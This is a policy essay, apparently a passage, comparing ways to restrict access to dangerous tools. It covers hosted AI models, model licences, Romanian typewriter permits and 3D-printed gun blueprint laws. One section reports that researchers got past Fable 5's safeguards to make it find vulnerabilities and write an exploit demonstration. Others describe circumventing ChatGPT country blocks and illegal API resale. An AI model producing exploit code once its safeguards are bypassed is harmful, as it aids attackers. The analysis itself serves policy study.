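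The government acted after Amazon researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company that later released the downloadable Kimi K3. If that is right, the order prevented little misuse of this kind, because anyone blocked could easily have used another model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, although it also reports that Commerce Department researchers tested its safeguards and found them extremely strong. In the government's defence, it had to act before anyone knew how far the technique could go, and a rule on a hosted model is easy to reverse.

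Nationality was also a poor basis for the check, because an American criminal could have used the same technique and the order excluded foreign defenders who wanted to repair their systems. Checking each person's record or purpose would target the danger better, but it would require far more information about every user.

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the "trusted partners" the government exempted on 26 June were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. By the time the government lifted the whole order four days later, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, so the developer took on more duties as the check on users ended.

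In *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, Kahn (2026) argues that the United States was still running what amounted to a licensing regime for advanced models, with unclear rules that officials seemed to invent as they went. He also reports that more American businesses had begun to talk about open-weight models because they no longer felt safe relying on a hosted model that the government might switch off. This is a journalist's impression, not a measurement, but an unpredictable licence on hosted models does give lawful users a reason to move to open-weight models, which nobody can license.

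### Vetted access and resold accounts

Providers also run their own licensing schemes. Anthropic first offered a Mythos model in April 2026 to a selected group of organisations, called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. In June it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and is open only to approved partners. OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 models at first to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request.

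Vetted access avoids much of the difficulty that defeated the nationality ban, because the provider deals with perhaps a hundred organisations instead of hundreds of millions of people. It can examine each organisation beforehand, monitor its use and cut off its access. The public still gets most of the model's abilities. The main drawback is for those outside the group. Chatham House notes that all the partners approved on 26 June were American, and argues that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis.

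The advantage to defenders is also temporary. Kahn describes a report that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had matched Mythos in a security firm's tests. He doubted it, because the tests seemed to show only that GLM-5.2 could find many of the same vulnerabilities. Mythos can also combine several of them into a working attack without human help. But he expected some open-weight model to do that within months. If the gap between closed and open models stays near Epoch AI's average of four months, a vetted group gets a head start of about four months to repair its systems.

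An approved user may also sell access to others, usually through an API, the connection that a customer's software uses to send requests to a hosted model. The reseller can pass along requests from strangers, and the provider sees only the reseller's name. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the lower cost of such attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

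Reselling account access undermines a licensing scheme more than straw purchases undermine gun licensing. A straw buyer hands over one weapon at a time, while a reseller can serve many customers from one account and keep using it. But the provider can look for heavy traffic from a single account, and closing that account cuts off all its customers at once.

The agency's finding shows that illicit resale exists and matters, but not how large it is, because it did not estimate how many attackers used resellers and how many used open-weight models. The agency also said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Stricter vetting for the most powerful hosted models would therefore probably have done little against these attacks, since cheap open models were good enough for many of them.

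### What happened when countries lost ChatGPT

Two natural experiments give some idea of how many people a block on a hosted model keeps out. In a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control affects one group but not a similar one, so they can compare the two. Both blocks sorted people by country, which is cruder than a licence, but they still test whether a provider can keep out people who want access.

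Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from the start of April 2023 until 28 April. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, in Italy, Austria and France. It estimated that the output of Italian developers fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. It also found that Italians searched more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, and made more use of Tor, a network for anonymous browsing.

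The revised paper that replaced the first did not confirm the drop. The first had counted output as publishing a finished version of a program, which only about 2.4% of the developers did on a given day, so a small change looked large. In the revision, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) used more than 36,000 people and broader measures. They found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced developers, though these developers did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to do some productive work in the first two business days. Kreitmeir and Raschky now described the evidence on VPNs as "tentative".

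*Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the Italian block, estimates that developers' productivity immediately fell by 8.7%. It adds that the true effect of losing ChatGPT would be larger than the measured one if some people kept using it through workarounds.

The Italian studies measured people's work, not their use of ChatGPT. Developers could switch to AI tools that remained legal, including Claude, Google's Bard and GitHub's coding assistant. A small effect on output could therefore mean that people evaded the block, switched tools, or had not depended much on ChatGPT. Searches for VPNs rose, which supports the first explanation but doesn't show how many people got round the block.

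Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, measured use more directly. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, and early users needed an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country to open an account. The researchers looked for signs of ChatGPT in preprints, which are scientific papers posted online before peer review. They had ChatGPT polish copies of abstracts written before it existed, and trained a program to tell the polished copies from the originals. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve". The researchers ran the program on preprints posted up to March 2024, drawn from collections of about 234,000 papers in biology and medicine and 106,000 in computing, physics and related fields.

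By August 2023, about 12.6% of abstracts showed signs of ChatGPT use. The share was 22.29% for preprints from China and 11.07% for preprints from countries with legal access. In the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, when it had no major public rival, use did not differ significantly between countries with and without access. Over the whole period, after adjustment for subject and month, use in the blocked countries was 7.9 percentage points higher in biology and medicine and 2.2 points higher in the other fields.

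Scientists in China may have wanted the tool more because it helps people write in English, so their use might have been even higher without the block. To test this, the researchers compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was again higher in the blocked countries, by 2.2 points. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out. Over 80% of the preprints from blocked countries came from China, so the comparison is largely between China and its neighbours, and Chinese scientists could differ from Korean or Japanese ones in many ways besides access.

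The detection program flagged between 2% and 4.5% of abstracts written before ChatGPT came out, which gives an idea of its false-positive rate. It could also miss scientists who used ChatGPT for other work but wrote their own abstracts. Chinese chatbots explain little of the gap, which appeared before the first major one opened to the public on 31 August 2023.

Bao and colleagues conclude that the restriction was ineffective in science, and the evidence supports them for the period they studied. A market in accounts, phone numbers and intermediary services developed quickly after the launch. In the formula for harm prevented, c, the share of people kept out, was apparently close to zero for scientists. Casual users may give up sooner than scientists, who are skilled, motivated and under pressure to publish in English. Earlier research on digital piracy, which Bao and colleagues cite, suggests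 that barriers deter at least casual users, even when determined users get past them. OpenAI also tightened its blocking in July 2024, after the period the study covers. A provider that examines each user's documents and behaviour should keep out more people than one that asks for a foreign phone number.

### Typewriters in communist Romania

Romania is one of the few states that have tried to license a general-purpose tool in people's homes. A decree of March 1983, under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, required private owners of typewriters to get authorisation from the police, who could refuse anyone with a criminal record or anyone they considered a danger to public order or state security. The decree also forbade owners to lend or rent out their typewriters, and reserved copying equipment for approved institutions. The aim was to stop people from circulating leaflets, anonymous letters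 and banned writing.

The system was designed to help the police trace anonymous pages. Typewriters develop small individual faults, such as a worn letter or one that strikes slightly too high. Owners had to give the police a typed specimen of every character each year, and again after repairs. The secret police, the Securitate, could then compare an anonymous page with the specimens to look for its author, much as investigators use a serial number to trace a gun.

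The comparison could not identify unregistered machines. In her memoir *Burying the Typewriter* (2012), the poet Carmen Bugan describes how her parents typed protest leaflets at night on a typewriter they hid in a hole in the garden. Her father went to prison in 1983 after staging a public protest in Bucharest. The same year, the engineer Radu Filipescu printed thousands of leaflets at home with improvised equipment, and the police arrested him while he was distributing them.

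Underground publishing remained much rarer in Romania than in Poland, and the Romanian regime lasted until December 1989, so registration may well have deterred many people from writing. But nobody can separate its effect from that of informers, long prison sentences and fear of the Securitate. Poland also had a far larger organised opposition.

A permit for printers or AI models in a democracy would have a different aim, and people could challenge a refusal in court, so the comparison is useful mainly for what it shows about enforcement. Romania had relatively few typewriters, each left a recognisable mark, and the police could enter homes more or less at will. Copies of an open-weight model are identical, so nobody can tell from the output which copy produced it, whereas a worn letter could identify a typewriter. Even with yearly specimens and a secret police force, the state caught Filipescu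 because he went out to deliver his leaflets.

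## Conditions of use written into model licences

Many developers publish open-weight models under a licence that forbids some uses. Unlike a state permit, such a licence comes from the developer, who offers it to everyone on the same terms without vetting them. It depends on copyright, which by default lets only the author of a work copy it, change it or pass it on. The developer lets others do these things on certain conditions. If a user breaks a condition, the matter is a dispute between the user and the developer, unless the use is also a crime.

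### Licences against harm and licences against free riding

The best-known bans on harmful uses are in the Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL. BigScience (2022), the research collaboration behind the language model BLOOM, wrote one called Open RAIL-M that any developer may adopt. It lets people use, alter, host and share a model free of charge, except for 13 purposes. These include breaking the law, exploiting minors, spreading provable falsehoods to hurt people, impersonating somebody without consent, predicting whether an individual will commit a crime, and giving medical advice, with no exception for doctors. The list does not mention malware, which probably only the general ban on illegal uses would cover. BigCode, a later project, added a malware ban to its own RAIL licence for the code-writing model StarCoder.

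In *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) counted 41,700 RAIL-licensed models on Hugging Face in January 2024, roughly a quarter of those they examined. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a use policy for 106 of the 500 most-downloaded models on the site. Another 307 had permissive open-source licences, which allow any use.

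Several recent commercial licences protect the developer's income. Under the terms on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, a company that sells access to language models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. Very large commercial products must also display the name "Kimi K3". Firms that use the model only internally are exempt from both rules. On harmful uses, the licence only requires users to comply with the law.

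The $20 million threshold applies to all of a company's revenue, not just what it earns from K3. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) ("Open-source models no longer want everyone to use them free") notes that a large cloud company could therefore need an agreement with Moonshot from the first day it offers K3. A start-up that earned $19 million, all of it from selling access to models, would not need one. Alibaba set a similar threshold of $50 million for its top Qwen model, Qwen3.8-Max, and extended it to companies that sell AI assistants for coding and office work. DeepSeek instead kept a standard permissive licence for its V4-Pro model and raised the price of its own hosted service.

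### How the conditions bind users

BigCode requires people to accept the StarCoder licence before they can get the model, and describes it as a contract as well as a licence of copyright and patents. Someone who gets the file from a friend skips this step, so the licence, Open RAIL-M, also requires anyone who shares the model or offers it as a hosted service to include the same restrictions in their own terms as "an enforceable provision" and give recipients a copy of the licence. This duty also covers altered versions and new models trained on the original's output to perform like it. For example, a company that builds a coding assistant on StarCoder has to bind its customers to the restrictions through its terms of service.

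The lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023) observed in *Open RAIL M Unclear* that the clause requires people to make the restrictions enforceable but not to enforce them, and that it leaves it unclear who could do so.

Open RAIL-M has no clause that ends a user's copyright permission after misuse. The permission is irrevocable but subject to the licence's terms, so the developer would have to argue that it never covered the forbidden use. The licence also reserves the developer's right to restrict misuse remotely. BigCode concedes that its model has "no built-in mechanism" for this, so the right is useful only where a host controls access.

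The remaining way to enforce a licence is a lawsuit. McDuff and colleagues list two remedies, a court order to stop using the model and monetary damages. The RAIL Initiative's explanatory post, *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, leaves enforcement to the discretion of whoever releases the model. A person harmed by a fake image or an unfair automated decision is usually not a party to the licence, and so depends on the developer to sue, and the developer may lack the money or the will. The developer must also learn of the breach, which is unlikely if the user runs the model at home.

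Moonshot's problem is much easier, because a company selling access to K3 has to advertise it. Huxiu reports that the head of the cloud company DigitalOcean confirmed a commercial agreement with Moonshot. It also cites a Reuters report that Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, seeking up to 30% of their revenue from K3 services, though none of the companies had confirmed any terms. Huxiu judges that the new licences have so far produced more negotiation than income. Still, the DigitalOcean deal suggests that a licence condition can influence a company that is easy to find and has something to lose.

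### What happens to the terms after release

Two audits by researchers at Queen's University in Canada followed licences from one developer to the next. The earlier one, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), searched GitHub projects for about 9,100 popular models from Hugging Face. It analysed each project's Python code to confirm that the project loaded the model and did not just mention it, which left 136,375 projects using 6,999 models. It then compared each model's licence with the licences in the project's own files, using a table of licence compatibility rules.

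The project's licence conflicted with the model's in 35.5% of the links between a model and a project (128,568 of 362,424). In 84.9% of these conflicts, a project under a permissive licence used a model with AI-specific terms, such as RAIL. Only 0.4% of the projects that used models with AI-specific terms kept those terms.

The 35.5% depends heavily on how one reads the licences. The researchers assumed that a project must carry the model's terms even if its own code has a different licence. The rate was 3.2% under the European Commission's compatibility table, which lacks rules for AI-specific licences. Many GitHub projects may also contain only an instruction to fetch the model from Hugging Face. Their developers could argue that they never distributed the model, and that users get its terms where they get the file. The 0.4% is harder to dismiss, because people who receive an application's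 code will rarely find the model's restrictions there. Carelessness seems a more likely cause than defiance, since choosing a different licence would have resolved 86.4% of the conflicts.

The later audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), covered the simpler obligations of the MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD licences. These permissive licences allow any use but require people who pass a work on to include the licence text and keep the copyright notice. The researchers traced 124,278 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it to an application that uses the model. They then scanned the files in the 28,724 chains where all three items had one of the permissive labels, looking for the full licence text and a notice naming the copyright holder.

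| Item with a permissive label | Number checked | Full licence text present | Text and copyright notice present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets on Hugging Face | 1,015 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Models on Hugging Face | 4,077 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Applications on GitHub | 16,408 | 91.9% | 74.2% |

Well-known organisations did no better, with both elements present in 7 of 462 items from 15 prominent publishers. The researchers attribute the contrast with GitHub partly to website design, since GitHub's conventions favour a separate licence file, while Hugging Face treats the licence mainly as a label on the model's page. Even when the original model was fully documented, only 121 of 2,104 links from a model to an application (5.75%) preserved the model's copyright notice.

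The scan may have missed some text in unusual places, and the matching missed reworded notices, but these errors could not account for gaps this large. A bigger limitation is that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data, and the audit could not trace the rest. The audit also excluded licences with use conditions, but its results are still relevant to them, because developers who do not pass on a copyright notice are unlikely to pass on 13 restrictions and bind their own users to them.

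Both audits examined paperwork and did not measure misuse. A project with no licence file may be harmless, such as a recipe app, and someone may use a model for harassment even if they keep every notice intact. Chae and colleagues consider it an open question how to measure whether better licences and documentation reduce misuse.

### Whether a court would enforce them

Courts have enforced the conditions of ordinary open-source licences, and the 2026 audit by Jewitt and colleagues cites two examples. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court treated such conditions as enforceable under copyright law. In *Entr'Ouvert v. Orange* (2024), the Paris Court of Appeal awarded substantial damages for breaches of a licence that requires people to share their source code. Neither case tested a ban on harmful uses of an AI model.

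A developer can enforce a ban in a model licence through copyright only if a court accepts that copyright covers the weights. Chae and colleagues think this doubtful, because copyright requires a human author, and they report no settled precedent. If copyright does not cover the weights, nobody needs the developer's permission to copy them, and the developer has to rely on contract.

A contract needs the user's agreement. Chae and colleagues note that American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website only links to when users have no actual notice of them. Requiring a click on "accept" should secure agreement from the first person who downloads a model. It does not bind someone who gets the model from a third party unless that party also obtained their agreement, and the audits suggest that few do.

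Some developers undermine their own conditions. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2% of the 500 models sampled. Alibaba published a usage policy for Qwen but released most of the sampled Qwen models under Apache 2.0, which allows the uses the policy forbids. The models' pages did not mention the policy.

Lawsuits can also lead to new licence conditions. The Chinese company MiniMax excluded the United States, the European Union, Britain and South Korea from the licence for its video model H3. According to Huxiu, MiniMax's head of developer relations said the United States was excluded because of a copyright lawsuit by Hollywood studios, while the company cited unsettled regulation for the others. Organisations in those places can apply to MiniMax for permission if they promise to take compliance measures, which is close to a state licensing users, except that a company grants the permission.

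### Whom the conditions can influence

Supporters of use conditions do not claim that they stop determined criminals. The RAIL Initiative argues that the possibility of enforcement deters people, but warns that restrictions alone may not be enough against some misuse. McDuff and colleagues, some of whom helped to create RAIL, add that a research team without lawyers would otherwise have to release a model with no restrictions or not release it at all. Developers also know their models' weaknesses. For example, a translation model that makes many mistakes may be fine for fun but dangerous for medical documents, and that distinction is hard to write into a general law.

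They also argue that corporations have legal teams that make sure they comply with the terms they accept. This is plausible, but their study covered who adopted the licences and why, not whether companies complied. The low rate in the 2025 audit does not refute their argument, because many GitHub projects are by individuals with no legal team.

Dodds argues in *Behavioural use licensing won’t fix the negative impacts of AI* that some people will simply ignore a licence, and that most of the harm may already have happened by the time a model's owner discovers a breach. Developers also cannot add a newly discovered danger to the terms that existing users have accepted. Dodds would rather governments regulated powerful AI much as they regulate medicines and pesticides.

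These arguments mostly concern different people. A licence probably stops almost nobody who runs a model at home to harass a neighbour, so for them c in the formula for harm prevented is close to zero. For an insurer planning to reject claims automatically, c could be considerably higher, because the insurer has lawyers, assets and a reputation. The conditions also give hosts a clear ground for removing a model after a breach, without waiting for a court.

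A further objection is that private parties set the rules. Chae and colleagues summarise earlier work by Kevin Klyman, who found that banned uses vary widely between developers. He considers such bans defensible only if they are clear, predictable and proportionate, and if society strongly agrees that the conduct is wrong. Almost everyone supports a ban on exploiting children, but the law already forbids it in most places, while the ban on medical advice adds more to the law but many people would reject it. BigCode replies that people will use its model worldwide, including in countries whose laws do not protect against some of these harms. People who think their use is harmless can ask the developer for an exception, which the developer can refuse.

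A private licence can also make a model easier for governments to restrict. Webster and Xu's *Kimi's Tightrope* makes this argument about the contract that Moonshot now requires hosting companies to sign. When American firms could simply download a Chinese model and sell access to it, the US government might have struggled to stop them, because a court could have treated the download as an exempt transfer of information. A signed agreement with Moonshot is plainly a transaction, so sanctions or a Commerce Department rule on deals with foreign adversaries could block it. Moonshot wrote the condition to earn money from its K3 model, but it may also have given Washington a way to restrict the American companies that host it.

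## Limits on sharing gun blueprints

Use conditions in a model's licence bind people by private agreement, but several governments have made it a crime to share gun blueprints or, in some places, just to have them. The rules on gun kits do little about someone who prints a gun at home, which takes only a printer, materials and a file. Everytown Law (2026), the legal arm of the gun-control group, argues that without limits on files anyone could download a gun "with no background check and no age verification".

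### From a takedown order to the Supreme Court

The dispute began in December 2012, when Thingiverse, a popular website for sharing 3D printer designs, removed designs for gun parts after the school shooting at Sandy Hook in Connecticut. Cody Wilson, a Texas law student who had recently founded Defense Distributed, responded by opening a site for files that others would not host. In May 2013 he published the files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol without a serial number.

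Within days the US State Department told Wilson to take the files down while it decided whether posting them broke arms export rules, which require a licence to give foreigners technical data about weapons. Wilson, the only publisher to receive the order, complied. News reports at the time said the files were downloaded about 100,000 times in two days, and copies soon appeared on file-sharing sites outside the department's reach.

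Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation sued the State Department in 2015, arguing that the order censored speech. A federal appeals court refused in 2016 to suspend the order while the case continued. It reasoned that files posted in the meantime would stay available, so a temporary win for the company would in practice be permanent. This is a reason to restrict a file before its release rather than after.

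In 2018 the government changed course and agreed in a settlement to let Defense Distributed publish the files and to pay almost $40,000 towards its legal costs. The company put the files back online in late July, but several states sued, and on 31 July a federal judge in Seattle stopped the government from carrying out the settlement. The government later moved most such files from the State Department's export rules to the Commerce Department's. The Commerce rules still effectively require a licence to post a ready-to-print gun file on the open internet.

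New Jersey also acted on its own. In July 2018 its attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed if it kept publishing files for the state's residents. According to the company's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), he also urged its internet providers to stop serving it. The company took the files off its website and for some months sent them to customers on USB drives. In November the legislature made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in New Jersey who lacked a gun-maker's licence or registration. When Defense Distributed went back online in 2020, it screened out unlicensed people in New Jersey and everyone outside the United States.

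New Jersey therefore changed the behaviour of a company in Texas. But the screening does not affect earlier copies, and the company claims in its petition that its releases in 2012–13 and 2018 had "millions of downloads".

The company's challenge to New Jersey's measures has lasted eight years, partly because the federal appeals courts covering Texas and New Jersey disagreed over which state should hear it. In the latest ruling, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case on 12 February. The company asked the Supreme Court in August to review it. New Jersey waived its right to respond, but the Court asked for a response and the state filed one on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). By early December the justices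 had not decided whether to take the case.

### What prosecutors have to prove

Governments have written laws against publishing the file, possessing the file, and making the gun.

| Law | Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, 2018 | Distributing a file | The defendant shared or offered a file that can program a printer to make a gun or component, and the recipient was an unlicensed person in the state | 10 years |
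| New South Wales, 2015 | Possessing a file | The defendant had or controlled a blueprint for making a gun on a printer or milling machine | 14 years |
| Tasmania, 2023 | Possessing a file | The defendant had or controlled a blueprint for making a gun, gun part or silencer on such a machine | 21 years |
| Colorado, 2026 | Making the object | The defendant knowingly used such a machine to make a potentially working gun or listed component | 364 days for a first offence |

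New Jersey prosecutors do not have to show that anyone printed anything. The state's law defines distribution to include advertising a file, displaying it or trying to share it, whether free or for money. Defense Distributed argued that the words "may be used" left publishers unsure what was banned, because a file that is useless to one programmer may be useful to another. The Third Circuit disagreed, holding that whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is a factual question that juries can answer, whatever else the file can do. Police may find it harder to identify who posted the file, which is easy with a company but much harder with an anonymous account abroad.

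In February 2026 California and the city of San Francisco brought a civil suit against two organisations that publish gun designs, according to the California Attorney General's *Ghost Gun Crackdown* (2026). A civil suit requires a lower standard of proof than a prosecution. Californian law forbids distributing code for printing gun parts to unlicensed people. It also forbids anyone to "knowingly, willfully, or recklessly" help with unlawful manufacture, according to the complaint as quoted by Bearing Arms (2026). Because recklessness is enough, the state need not prove that a publisher wanted anyone to break the law.

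Possession is easier to prove, since police who seize a phone already have the evidence. According to a comparison of the Australian laws by South Australia Police, a person can also possess a blueprint by controlling a copy on somebody else's computer, even in another jurisdiction. New South Wales exempts licensed gun-makers and police staff, and allows a defence of innocent possession, which the defendant has to prove.

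In New South Wales, possessing a gun blueprint file carries a maximum sentence of 14 years, more than the 10 years for making an ordinary firearm without authority but less than the 20 years for making a pistol, according to O'Brien Solicitors' *3D printed guns NSW*. The firm adds that actual sentences are usually well below the maximum. The 21-year figure for Tasmania comes from *Daring AM*, an article on the trade site 3DPrint.com. The Tasmanian offence covers only files for making firearms or firearm parts, according to Tasmania Police's *Digital blueprints of firearms and firearm parts* (2024).

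More places made it an offence to possess gun blueprints in 2026. South Australia's law took effect on 19 February and carries up to 15 years in prison, according to South Australia Police's *New Legislation 3D Digital Blueprints for Firearms*. New Jersey banned possession by unlicensed people, and Washington passed a law that covers both the files and the making of guns, according to News From The States' *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms*.

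Colorado's legislators considered similar restrictions. In February 2026 their bill covered possession of printing instructions, according to the Colorado House Judiciary Committee's *Bill Summary for HB26-1144* (2026). In March it would have banned distributing them, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1144* (2026). The law that the governor signed on 4 May contains neither restriction.

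Colorado's *House Bill 26-1144* (2026) bans using a 3D printer or computer-controlled milling machine to make a gun, an unfinished frame or receiver, a large-capacity magazine or a rapid-fire device. A second offence is a felony. The bill exempts federally licensed manufacturers, accredited gunsmithing courses and props that cannot fire. In New South Wales, by contrast, a man faced prison for printing replicas, including a rifle from the video game *Halo*, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Sydney Man Faces Prison over 3D Printed Replica Firearms*.

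Colorado's law does not restrict people who only read or share a design, but police cannot bring a case against them until they have begun to make something. A ban on possessing designs lets police act earlier, but on much weaker evidence that the person meant to make a gun, because a student, a journalist or a curious teenager might have the same file as a would-be killer.

### Whether a design file is speech

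The First Amendment stops American governments from restricting speech without a strong justification. The dispute over whether it covers computer code began in the 1990s, when the government treated publishing encryption software online as an export that required a licence. A professor who wanted to publish his own encryption code challenged the rule in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, and in 1999 the federal appeals court for the western states sided with him. It held that source code, the human-readable form of a program, was expressive as cryptographers used it, because they used it to explain their ideas and check each other's work. A dissenting judge called the code "a building tool". The court later withdrew the decision for a rehearing that never took place, so it is not binding.

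In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court went further and treated all source code as protected. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. On this view, what the code does matters only when a court later asks whether the government's reasons justify the restriction.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the appeal in the DVD program case, the court agreed that code is speech when it conveys information to another programmer. It still upheld the ban on the program because the law was aimed only at what the code did. Proving that a file is speech therefore does not guarantee the right to publish it.

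In the New Jersey case, the Third Circuit accepted that code can be speech but held that purely functional code gets no First Amendment protection. The publisher must first show that the code in question expresses something. To decide whether it does, a judge considers the type of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, the code's purpose, and what it communicates, if anything. The court found that Defense Distributed had listed file types and asserted that they had artistic and political value, without explaining what the files did or conveyed. The company had turned down a chance to add these details.

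The court therefore never decided whether a gun blueprint is speech. The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* emphasizes that the ruling is narrower than a holding that all gun design files are unprotected. The Second Amendment Foundation complained in *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) that the dismissal rested largely on "legal technicalities".

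The best argument for protection, which the company makes in its petition, is that courts should treat the files as speech before asking whether the state may restrict them. Courts already do this with threats and incitement, despite their harmful effects. If a judge can deny a file protection at the start because it has a function, the state never has to justify the restriction. The petition adds that the files make nothing by themselves. People can study or alter a design on screen, and making the object also takes more software, a machine, materials and judgement. Nearly all code has a function, so the Third Circuit's test could affect programmers who have nothing to do with guns.

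The best argument for allowing restrictions is that code should not get First Amendment protection merely because it can convey information. The Third Circuit cited the law professor Orin Kerr's observation that robbing a bank is the most instructive way to teach someone how to rob a bank. The First Amendment does not protect the robbery. If it protected all code automatically, the court reasoned, laws against distributing ransomware would be in doubt. Other courts have treated navigational charts as products, closer to a compass than to a book. A file that a printer can use directly also seems closer to a compass, and New Jersey's law does not restrict histories of the Liberator or debates about it.

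The state's argument is stronger for ready-to-print files, whose users may never look at the contents, and the company's is stronger for editable designs that an engineer would study. The Third Circuit conceded that design files may not fit neatly into the categories that courts developed for ordinary programs.

Because *Corley* upheld a restriction on code that counted as speech, the main practical question is probably whether the state has to justify a file ban with evidence. The answer will also matter for AI, where opponents of restrictions make similar arguments about model weights. According to the company's petition, a federal judge in Florida found the Third Circuit's test persuasive two weeks after the ruling and refused temporary protection in a case brought by a gun-file publisher.

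### Evidence on effects

A state would have little evidence to show a court that file bans reduce gun crime, because no study appears to have isolated the effect of such a ban. This is partly because people in a state with a ban can get the files from elsewhere. Several states also passed their bans together with other gun laws. Police counts such as California's also combine printed guns with kit guns, which law enforcement officials say are far more common, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New California ghost gun lawsuit takes aim at company* (2026).

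The broadest count comes from Stefan Schaufelbühl, Nicolas Florquin and two other researchers, who gathered 186 cases involving printed firearms from media and police reports around the world. According to *Daring AM*, they found a sharp rise since 2021, and most cases were in North America, Europe and Oceania. The true number is probably higher because the count includes only reported cases, and part of the rise may reflect growing attention from police and journalists. The figures can't be used to judge whether bans work because they don't compare similar places with and without one.

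New South Wales has banned possession of gun blueprint files since 2015, but *Daring AM* reports that police seized extensive supplies of printed gun parts there in 2024. The ban has not ended printing in the state, though there might have been more printing without it, and the seizures may partly reflect closer policing.

One case from New South Wales illustrates how police use the offence. Morandin reports that the state's counter-terrorism team charged a 26-year-old man after officers with a search warrant allegedly found a blueprint on his phone. Police were already investigating the import of firearm components. In such a case, police can lay a charge before a gun exists, as the offence's supporters want. The offence is much less likely to catch people whom police have no other reason to search.

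File limits may do more to stop teenagers than committed criminals. The Los Angeles Times reports that San Diego police found printed guns and parts in the home workshop of a 16-year-old who they believed was planning a school shooting. Maryland police found a printer and several guns at the homes of two pupils who had taken guns to school, according to News From The States. Licensed dealers cannot sell guns to people under 18, and some teenagers would probably give up if the files were harder to find, so c in the formula for harm prevented could be well above zero for them. But the San Diego case happened in a state that already bans distributing the files to unlicensed people, so such a ban does not stop every teenager.

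State laws also have limited reach over sellers in other states. News From The States describes a New York case in which police linked an alleged ghost-gun dealer to at least eight shootings in New Jersey. Even if New Jersey kept every blueprint from its residents, people could still bring in guns from a neighbouring state.

Websites can remove files without a legal ban. In July 2025, after Manhattan's district attorney raised the matter, Thingiverse agreed to use automated screening to find gun designs. This probably hinders casual searchers much more than determined people, since Thingiverse's removals in 2012 led Wilson to open a site for gun files. Screening can also flag harmless designs, such as toys and film props that look like guns.

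Some officials in California have turned their attention from gun files to printing materials. In October 2026 San Diego County, working with Giffords, sued Polymaker, which makes plastic filament for 3D printers. The county alleges that the company deliberately marketed filament for making illegal guns. Polymaker did not respond to the Los Angeles Times. Unlike a file, filament has to be manufactured and shipped, so its makers are easier to regulate than people who upload files anonymously. But hobbyists use the same filament to print everything else, and a seller cannot tell from an order what the buyer will make.

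## 3D printers that refuse to print guns

Blueprint bans apply to people who share or keep a file. In 2026 New York and California passed laws aimed at the printer instead. Both rely on blocking technology, which is software or hardware in a printer that checks each file and blocks those it identifies as gun parts. This would apply equally to every owner each time they tried to print something, whereas a background check would screen buyers once, at the time of purchase.

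California already forbids anyone without a state gun-maker's licence to make a gun on a 3D printer, but police rarely know what people print at home. Supporters hope that a lock in the printer would enforce the ban there. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) quotes the bill's author, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, on a raid in Santa Rosa where police seized three printers and 167 guns, but 150 of those guns had obliterated serial numbers and so probably came from factories. Everytown, which sponsored the bill, has a better example from San Jose, where an 18-year-old had two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in a bedroom.

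### How a printer would recognise a gun part

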